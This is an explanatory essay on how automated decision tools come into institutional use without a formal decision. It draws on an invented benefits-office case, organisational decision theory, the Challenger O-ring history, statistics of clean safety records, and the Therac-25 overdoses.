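# How automated decision systems come into institutional use without a decision to adopt them

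## What it means to adopt a tool without deciding to

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, ranks or strongly shapes a decision about a person or a physical process. Many such systems come into use without the orderly process organisations like to describe, in which someone identifies a need, compares products, tests one and signs an approval. Instead, staff start using a program because it is available, others copy them, and after some months the organisation's decisions depend on it, although nobody with the authority to approve that dependence has done so. Examples come from spaceflight, medical devices, policing, hospitals and AI development.

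In an invented example, a caseworker at a benefits office that decides disability claims starts pasting files into a free online summarising tool. It shortens forty pages to one, and she checks the summary against the file. Two colleagues ask how she works so quickly, and she shows them. The IT staff notice the traffic, find no rule against the site and leave it open. By spring most of the team uses the tool and the backlog has shrunk. The team leader tells headquarters that a trial of automated summaries has gone well, though no one had set up a trial. In the summer an administrator adds a box for the summary to the case template because everyone already writes one. New recruits learn to start with the summary. Within a year caseworkers open the full file only when a claimant appeals.

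A decision point is a step at which a named person must approve a use before it starts or continues. This office had none, though several occasions could have served as one. The caseworker could have asked her supervisor before she pasted in the first file. The IT staff could have asked what the site was for, but they only settled a question about network rules. The team leader could have proposed a trial in which a sample of summaries was checked against the files. The administrator decided only how a form should be laid out. Apart from the first caseworker, who should not have sent medical records to an outside website, these people all dealt sensibly with the matter in front of them. None of them considered whether the official deciding a claim should rely on a machine's summary of it.

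By the end of the year the tool is in de facto deployment, meaning that real decisions depend on it, whatever its official status. It may not be on the office's list of approved software. The office has deployed the tool if, without it, claims would be decided differently or would no longer be decided on time.

Default conversion occurs when a tool comes into use in practice without anyone with authority deciding on that use. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers have studied parts of the phenomenon under other names, including function creep and status quo bias, and the philosopher Langdon Winner called the wider condition technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. The label excludes cases where a minister orders a bad system into service, because the minister has made a decision. It can include official software that an organisation bought and approved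 for one task, if the software comes to be used for another without a new decision.

### Three routes

Availability means how little money, permission and effort a member of staff needs to start using a tool. When they need almost none, people infer that because they can use the tool, they are allowed to. This follows only if whoever made the tool available had considered this use of it. In the benefits office, the IT staff had considered only whether the site broke a network rule, and a supplier that offers a free account has thought even less about disability claims.

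A clean record is a history of use in which no one has observed a failure, or at least a disaster. Inferring from it that the tool is safe assumes that people would have noticed a failure. The strength of the inference therefore depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone notices a failure and attributes it to the tool. If a tool fails in a share p of its uses, and staff detect a share d of the failures, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent uses is (1 − pd)^n. Suppose that 2 in every 100 summaries omit a fact that would have changed the outcome, and that the team handles 200 claims. If staff catch every omission, they have less than a 2 per cent chance of a clean record. If they catch only one in twenty, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, even though on average about four claimants receive the wrong decision. A claimant who loses because of an omitted fact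 will probably blame the office or her doctor. A record of this kind also underlies what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because no disaster follows.

Pilot success is the most respectable of the routes because a pilot looks deliberate. A pilot is use limited in scale and time, meant to inform a later decision on wider use. Its success shows that the tool is ready for general use only if the pilot measured what matters there, under similar enough conditions, yet people infer readiness from the success alone. An office can learn little from volunteers who check every summary about how the tool will work for recruits who check none, and a shorter backlog is evidence only about speed. The later decision may also never take place, because calling the pilot a success seems to settle it, and the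 tool stays in use past the time limit without anyone deciding to extend it.

One route often leads to another. People start using a tool because it is available, their use builds up a record, and eventually someone describes that record as a pilot.

### Why organisations let it happen

To explain why an organisation full of competent people leaves individuals' bad inferences uncorrected, we need an account of how organisations choose. The most useful is Cohen, March and Olsen's *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which describes "organised anarchies": organisations with inconsistent goals, a poor understanding of their own processes, and members who drift in and out of any given decision. They thought that the description fitted any organisation part of the time, and public and educational ones conspicuously. In an organised anarchy, four streams move more or less independently: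 problems, solutions, participants, and the occasions on which people expect a decision. Decisions result when the streams happen to meet. A solution can exist before anyone has a problem for it, as with their example of a computer, which they called "an answer actively looking for a question".

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a simulation with ten choices, ten decision makers and twenty problems over twenty periods. Problems become attached to choices, and each one adds to the energy that a choice requires. Participants put their energy into whichever available choice looks nearest to completion, and problems move by the same rule. Participants make choices in three ways. In a decision by resolution, they work on the attached problems until they solve them, which is what most people mean by deciding. In a decision by oversight, the choice comes up while the relevant problems are attached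 to other choices, and participants make it quickly without considering those problems. In a decision by flight, problems block a choice for some time and then move to a more attractive one, so participants can make the original choice although the problems remain unsolved.

Both of the less familiar styles are easy to imagine in the benefits office. Adoption by oversight could happen if the summarising tool began to charge and a finance officer approved the subscription among thirty others in the last week of the budget year, while everyone who worries about accuracy was busy with an audit. Adoption by flight could happen if managers argued for months over whether the summaries were accurate enough, until headquarters announced a general review of data policy and the accuracy question moved there. The managers would then approve the summaries in an afternoon because accuracy was no longer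 theirs to discuss, and the minutes would record an ordinary decision.

Across 324 simulated situations, about 40 per cent of choices resolved problems. On average, the simulated organisations left one choice in ten unmade but 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Under hierarchical arrangements, 86 per cent of important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, without resolving problems, compared with 54 per cent of unimportant early ones. The paper links this result to the important choices in real organisations that "often appear to just happen".

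These percentages come from a computer simulation, not a sample of offices, and they depend on assumptions about energy and attention that the three researchers drew mainly from studies of universities. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, note that critics have called the original a metaphor rather than a model and have faulted it for being deterministic. They rebuild it with queues that match problems, people and solutions at random. The original's terms withstand these criticisms better than its numbers do, but they don't fully cover the benefits office. In the simulation every choice comes up for decision at some point, whereas the office, as first described, never held a meeting about summaries.

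Research on individual choice helps to fill that gap. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked them to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and to choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version the inheritance came as cash. In the other versions a large part of it was already in one of the four investments, and students were told that switching would cost almost nothing. When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47 per cent chose them, compared with 32 per cent in the neutral version and 21 per cent when the money was in another investment. The options and their returns were the same throughout, so only the starting position can account for a systematic difference.

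The groups were small (the 47 per cent is nine students out of nineteen), no money was at stake, and not every option followed the pattern. But the general effect has held up. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with samples of 311 and 316 American participants, found strong support in three of the four scenarios tested, including the investment portfolio. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices by Harvard University employees. Only about 3 per cent changed their health plan in a given year, and employees who had enrolled before 1980 held the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan two to four times as often as new enrollees of similar age.

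Status quo bias is better at explaining why a tool stays than why it arrives. On the first day, the paper file is the status quo and the bias protects it. After six months, the summary is the status quo, and a manager who wants the full file back must argue for a change. The office never compared the two on equal terms in between. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also note a difference that matters for default conversion. Their experiments always spelled out an alternative, but in ordinary life people often have to recognise first that there is a decision to make, and they may never do so.

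### Function creep, and whether it is an exception

An institution can also keep a tool while gradually changing what it uses the tool for. This is called function creep when the new use differs in kind from the original one. Dahl and Sætnan (2009) examined it in forensic DNA databases, and their title, *It all happened so slowly*, describes how people usually experience it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analysed it. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a data-processing system's proper activity, and one that is contestable for that reason. In the benefits office, the summary began as an aid to reading the file and became a substitute for reading it, though no step was large enough to provoke an argument and the software did not change. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation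 by people's failure to acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs discussion.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that this treats the normal condition of algorithmic systems as a deviation. Developers build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them. A company that installs a system to control entry to its grounds can also use it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. Kornweitz calls creep the "modus operandi" of such systems and writes that calling it an exception suggests that designers control how their systems are used. He also argues that dominant interests get to say what a system's proper purpose was.

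Others share his first point. Prins, in *Function creep* (2011), called function creep an inherent feature of innovation. De Vries, in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?", 2011), thought it almost impossible to prevent, though procedures and democratic control could check some of the abuse. Some writers resist the suggestion that technology spreads by itself. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen complain that such determinism is still common in studies of surveillance, and they cite Dahl and Sætnan's rival explanation, that creep happens because users are creative.

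Kornweitz is probably right about how common repurposing is, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a new use. It is a weaker objection to the definition, because a change can be routine and still go unacknowledged. His question about who decides a system's proper purpose is harder to answer. If a vendor describes its product as good for anything, no use can count as a departure from its purpose. Asking whether anyone approved a particular use, rather than what the system's true purpose is, avoids this problem.

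One of his own examples falls outside default conversion. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data-analytics and defence firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, although the Programme said Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. A merely possible use had put people at risk, which is a real harm, but no decision yet depended on that use.

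### A test for particular cases

Three questions sort the cases: who had authority over this use, did they approve this use, and what evidence did they have?

"This use" covers the tool, the task, the people it affects and how much the output counts in the decision. Approval to buy a licence therefore doesn't include approval to summarise medical evidence. Even if summaries are approved for caseworkers who read the file, that approval doesn't extend to caseworkers who don't. In the benefits office, the head of claims would have the authority to approve the use, but she approved nothing, and the only evidence being shared was a shorter backlog.

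A manager who knows about a use and says nothing has arguably allowed it, and staff will take the silence as permission. Under the test, silence is not approval, because the manager has not had to state what they were approving, but what the manager knew still matters for blame. Sometimes the first question has no answer, because the organisation never gave anyone authority over uses of that kind. Conversion is easiest then, and rules that name an approver in advance exist largely to prevent it.

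A signature doesn't show that an institution decided to adopt a tool either, since the finance officer in the last week of the budget year also signed, so the test includes evidence. The strongest evidence for a predictive tool is external validation, in which people other than the maker test the model on data and sites that weren't used to build it. The maker's own figures and pilots that measured only speed are weaker evidence. If someone with authority approved the use on poor evidence, the fault is a bad decision, perhaps one made by oversight. The case is default conversion if nobody with authority approved the use, even if the tool turns out to work well. An approval given after a year of use counts from the date it was given, and it is often based on little more than the lack of recorded problems during that year.

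## Space Shuttle O-rings: what a record without disaster can show

A clean record is stronger evidence when a failure would be hard to miss, as the loss of a space shuttle would be. NASA had flown its shuttles 24 times without losing one before it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, and all seven people on board died.

The part that failed in the Challenger accident was an O-ring, a rubber seal. The accident is relevant here because experienced engineers and managers reasoned from a clean record much as the benefits office did, and they documented their reasoning extensively. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, collected their memos, flight reviews and testimony. The accident is not a case of default conversion, because an O-ring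 is not an automated decision system and officials signed for every shuttle flight.

### Damage, flight by flight

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a primary rubber ring had to seal the joint, with a secondary ring behind it in case the first failed. Putty was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected any gas to reach them.

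Engineers doubted the design before the first flight. In 1977 Thiokol used water to pressurize a case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened slightly where the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

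By December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the pressure rose. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. Programme rules required a backup, so Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. He later testified that people in the programme thought the boosters were "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Several managers continued to treat the secondary ring as a backup in all but exceptional cases.

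In the meantime, on the second flight in November 1981, hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody raised this at the readiness review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with two damaged rings, and Thiokol filed a report. The company thought gas was passing through small holes in the putty and striking the rings in narrow jets. Its engineers calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held pressure. Marshall recorded that the problem was not a constraint on future launches.

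That left a margin of about 5 per cent on a part that should not have eroded at all. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the model behind the figure. The model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some points lay at twice the curve's value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Officials also claimed that the seals had "a safety factor of three", because the erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman rejected this, arguing that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and had no safety factor.

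One of NASA's pre-flight checks probably added to the damage. Technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

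In January 1985 the fifteenth flight took off with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. For the first time, gas got past a primary ring in one of the joints between cases, and it blackened the grease behind the ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The briefing that went up through Marshall was 18 pages long, but only one chart was presented at the headquarters review, and it didn't mention temperature.

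The damage was worse on the seventeenth flight. When Thiokol took apart one of its nozzle joints in June 1985, the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, though the maximum in Thiokol's latest model was 0.070 inches. The primary ring had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until someone resolves a problem or gives good reason to think it will not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that technicians had tested this joint at only 100 pounds per square inch, so a stronger test would catch the next bad ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between cases. Mulloy answered that those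 joints already had the stronger test.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote up the case for closing the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the chairman asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff then recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was an error and was why the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

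### How the standard moved

The O-ring papers show people working quite hard, although Vaughan's term for what happened, the normalization of deviance, can sound like carelessness. They found a departure from the standard, looked for a cause and settled on one they thought they understood. They used the damage they had seen to work out how much they could tolerate. When the next flight came back with less damage than that, they took it as support for the limit, although they had set the limit so that such damage would fall within it. When damage on a flight exceeded the limit, they found a special cause and kept the limit for all other cases.

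After this had happened enough times, damage within the limit no longer seemed notable. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, reviewed the anomaly reports after the accident and found that the booster office had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had logged it from one flight to the next. When a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the damage limit for flying had risen as the damage increased, Mulloy agreed.

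Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had begun with a rule from aviation that two sample engines had to run for twice a given time without failing before it certified an engine for that time. In one set of turbine blades, the earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then abandoned the doubling and set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

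Each new limit came with a calculation or a test, but nobody went back to the original expectation, that gas would not touch the rings, and asked whether the joint still met it. People who relax limits this way don't feel that they are lowering a standard, which is partly why Vaughan's idea has been applied well outside spaceflight, recently to AI laboratories.

### Who had to prove what

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. That evening, in a conference call with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

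The several accounts the Commission heard of what followed agree on the main points. NASA staff asked Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer most worried about the seals, to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

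Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Its senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reviewed the question without the engineers, and the company changed its recommendation. Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to show that it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

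By then the decision depended more on the burden of proof than on the evidence, because nobody could show whether the seals would hold at a temperature at which they had never flown. The usual rule required proof that they would hold, and would have stopped the launch. But the rule had been reversed to require proof that they would fail, so the launch was allowed. The 24 flights without a disaster made this reversal look reasonable.

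NASA had many decision points, but they covered only what someone had thought to list. No launch rule covered joint temperature, so Mulloy judged that the launch needed no waiver and that the dispute could stay at his level. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director heard of it. Early the next morning, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster. The team did not report it because there was no rule on surface temperature either. The launch director told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' recommendation.

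### What 24 flights can show

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights is a statistical argument. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out a standard way to test it in a 1983 medical journal paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If every flight has the same chance p of disaster, whatever happened on the others, the chance of n flights without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

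*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. For 24 flights, the rule gives an upper limit of 12.5 per cent on the rate of fatal accidents, and the exact calculation gives 11.7 per cent. A shuttle with a fatal accident once in every eight or nine flights, on average, would still have had a one in twenty chance of reaching January 1986 without one.

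Feynman reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily flights, while the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Twenty-four flights would pass without disaster 79 per cent of the time at the engineers' rate and almost always at the managers' rate, so a record of 24 safe flights gave almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Bringing the upper bound down to the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

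An upper bound is a pessimistic figure rather than an estimate, and some statisticians think it is a poor basis for decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the 3/n rule, warns that the pessimism grows when someone combines several bounds, as an engineer might when adding up the risks of many parts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the event. Without such knowledge, the result depends on a somewhat arbitrary starting point. After 24 clean flights, starting with all failure rates equally likely gives an estimated risk of 1 in 26, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 1 in 50.

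NASA did have prior knowledge, because a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman left out the early faults of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for a mature rocket. He thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. Each shuttle had two boosters, so at a rate of 1 in 50 per rocket there would still have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 flights without a booster failure. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. But they had little to use instead, since NASA's risk assessments for the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

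### Failures that nobody notices

This assumes that someone would notice every failure, which is true of a lost shuttle but not of a wrongly decided benefits claim. If someone notices each failure with probability d, the chance of a clean record is (1 − pd)^n, as in the benefits office, and the same steps give an upper bound on p of about 3/(nd).

With 1,000 uses and every failure noticed, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If people notice only one failure in fifty (d = 0.02), it rises to 15 per cent, because 1,000 uses then provide only as much assurance as 20 fully observed ones. If d is zero, there is no bound, and the tool could be failing every time. A clean record cannot show what d is, so somebody has to measure it separately, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many of them people notice.

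The seals fell between these extremes. Inspectors could examine a ring only after the booster was recovered from the sea and taken apart, and the boosters from the fourth flight sank. The worst damage before Challenger occurred on the seventeenth flight, but inspectors didn't find it until eight weeks after the launch, and NASA flew another mission in that time. Managers who checked the record in early June 1985 would not have seen it.

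The clean flight record of the shuttle's software was better evidence of reliability, because people had looked hard for failures beforehand. Feynman judged the checking of its more than 250,000 lines to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested each release as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious even though no one had been in danger. Such errors had turned up only about six times. Yet some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, which would have used the good record to justify reducing the tests that made it credible.

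### Why the earlier flights did not cover a cold morning

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials and constant conditions. NASA changed the putty in 1983 and the leak-test pressure in 1984 and 1985, so the 24 flights were not repeated trials of one joint. Mild weather also protected the flights, though nobody had planned it. The seal's weakness appears in the cold, so twenty warm launches can't count as twenty separate tests of the seal.

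Thiokol had evidence of that weakness. In 1985 its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. In flight, the O-ring had a fraction of a second to seal the joint. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

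The flight records pointed the same way, but on the eve of the launch the managers looked only at flights with damaged seals. Those ranged from 53 to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the flights with no damage are included. The Commission counted damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. These figures match the joints between cases in its flight table, and the twenty include the flight whose boosters sank. Without that flight, and if temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 23 would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 250. That overstates the case a little, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, but it was nearly enough evidence for a manager deciding whether to wait for a warmer day.

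*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating the chance of an event to another quantity, to data from the flights before Challenger. It estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints was at least 13 per cent at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature at Challenger's launch, and about 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C). The coldest flight in the data was 22°F warmer than Challenger's launch, so the precision of the 13 per cent figure is doubtful, but the higher risk in the cold is consistent with the laboratory tests.

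The upper bound leads to a similar conclusion with less effort. Only four earlier flights had launched at 63°F or below, and four flights without disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. No earlier flight had launched below 53°F, so the record without disaster set no limit on the failure rate for the colder launch NASA was considering.

Counting only disasters also ignores most of the evidence from the flights. No joint had yet failed completely, but in the Commission's table, 14 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters were recovered had erosion, soot or heat marks on a seal, including 12 of the last 15.

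### Did the managers know?

Talk of normalization may be too kind to the people involved, who on a harsher reading understood the danger and flew anyway to keep to the schedule and keep the contract. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Much evidence supports this view. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that a failure in a joint between cases could kill people, and his colleague Robert Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a repair. Thiokol's own presentation had used the words "accept risk". The Commission found that the company changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

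Vaughan replies in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved were following NASA's procedures, not breaking them, and that in doing so they came to see the damage as acceptable. Much of the testimony is consistent with this. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy sent an urgent message demanding a list of every case of erosion, which he would have been unlikely to do if he meant to hide the problem. Boisjoly, who fought hard against the launch, told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. He objected to going beyond that experience, but he had accepted, at least for a time, that the shuttle could fly despite damage to the seals.

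Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years before 1986 than for the evening before the Challenger launch. By then the engineers who knew the seals best had explicitly recommended against launching, and the managers did not pass this on to the officials who would make the final decision. Any manager who honestly believed the joint was safe was relying on flights made in warmer weather, and that belief did not make the joint less likely to fail.

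## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: software trusted because earlier versions had worked

A program that has run correctly for years can fail when engineers copy it into a new machine, because its instructions are the same but the machine around it may have changed. This risk might be easier to miss than with a rubber seal, since software does not stiffen in the cold or wear out. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, inherited software took over safety work that hardware used to do, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight because code that had always worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster trajectory.

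### Taking out the interlocks

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so we have only partial information about how the manufacturer developed the software.

The Therac-25's manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier machines with a French firm, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 could also treat patients with a beam of electrons. Both were older CGR machines to which the partners had added a minicomputer for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam from starting when something is out of place.

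AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset. It began selling the machine in late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven. One programmer had developed the software over several years from the 1972 Therac-6 program, and AECL borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. Because the computer could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all the interlocks from its earlier machines.

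The interlocks mattered because the machine made two different beams. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. For electron treatment, magnets on the turntable spread a weak beam over the treatment area. X-ray treatment needed a beam with about 100 times the current, which struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient got a huge dose. On the Therac-25, the software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

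In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. The quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

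The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relied on earlier machines, requiring AECL to show only that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market.

AECL had the authority to rely on software and chose to do so, which makes this more a bad decision than a case of default conversion. But the choice was less deliberate than it looks, because the quality assurance manager apparently learned only after the accidents that the program contained Therac-20 routines. He can hardly have approved them as a patient's main protection.

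### How AECL and the hospitals answered the first reports

On 3 June 1985, in Marietta, Georgia, a woman having electron treatment felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had absorbed one or two radiation doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical treatment is about 200 rads. Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The woman had sued by November, but AECL still did not investigate.

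In July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed after each pause until the machine locked after the fifth. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The operator had followed standard practice. A therapist elsewhere reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and staff had come to treat the stoppages as a nuisance because they had never hurt anyone.

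AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, improved that part of the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". The clinic's consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and Canadian regulators asked for one too, but AECL did not install it. The regulators also wanted dose-rate faults to stop treatment completely, but AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

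The next known overdose was in December, in Yakima, Washington, where a woman developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later said that he and his colleagues had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed safety improvement of five orders of magnitude, a figure calculated for a switch that may never have failed.

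The hospitals had some excuse, since each saw only one puzzling burn and even staff with good physics support could not examine the software. US rules at the time required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. AECL had less excuse, because by early 1986 it had received Still's question, a lawsuit, the Hamilton injury and the letter from Yakima.

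### The fault at Tyler and the fuses in Chicago

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and pressed return through the other entries, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the Therac-25 paused, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient had already been burned and was getting up to find help. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

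AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction. According to the Tyler physicist, they told him AECL knew of no overexposures by any Therac-25. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

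This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, which depended on how fast she typed. Once she reached the bottom of the screen, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register a change of mode. If she switched from X-rays to electrons within those eight seconds, another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays. The software apparently had no check for a mismatch. The centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before this happened, but the operator had become a faster typist, so her earlier treatments probably tested the software less thoroughly than her later ones.

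Therac-20 users heard informally about the overdoses at Tyler and wondered about their own machines. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived. This might happen three times a week and then not for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment data blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. Nobody had been hurt because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the spread of the electron beam and kept the beam from starting.

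The software on a Chicago university's Therac-20 had been failing for as long as the university had owned the machine, but the interlocks had prevented overdoses, and fuses had blown instead. The Therac-20 had a clean record because of its interlocks, and AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without them.

Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam in a share p of treatments, and the interlocks miss a share q of those. Patients are then injured in a share pq of treatments, and a record without injuries limits only that product. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 treatments without an injury put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on pq. If the interlocks miss one dangerous beam in a thousand, the software could still be setting one up in every ten treatments. Without the interlocks, patients would be exposed to a dangerous beam in one treatment in ten.

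Staff in Chicago could see every blown fuse, so the evidence needed to correct the record was available. For years, however, they did not attribute the blown fuses to the software.

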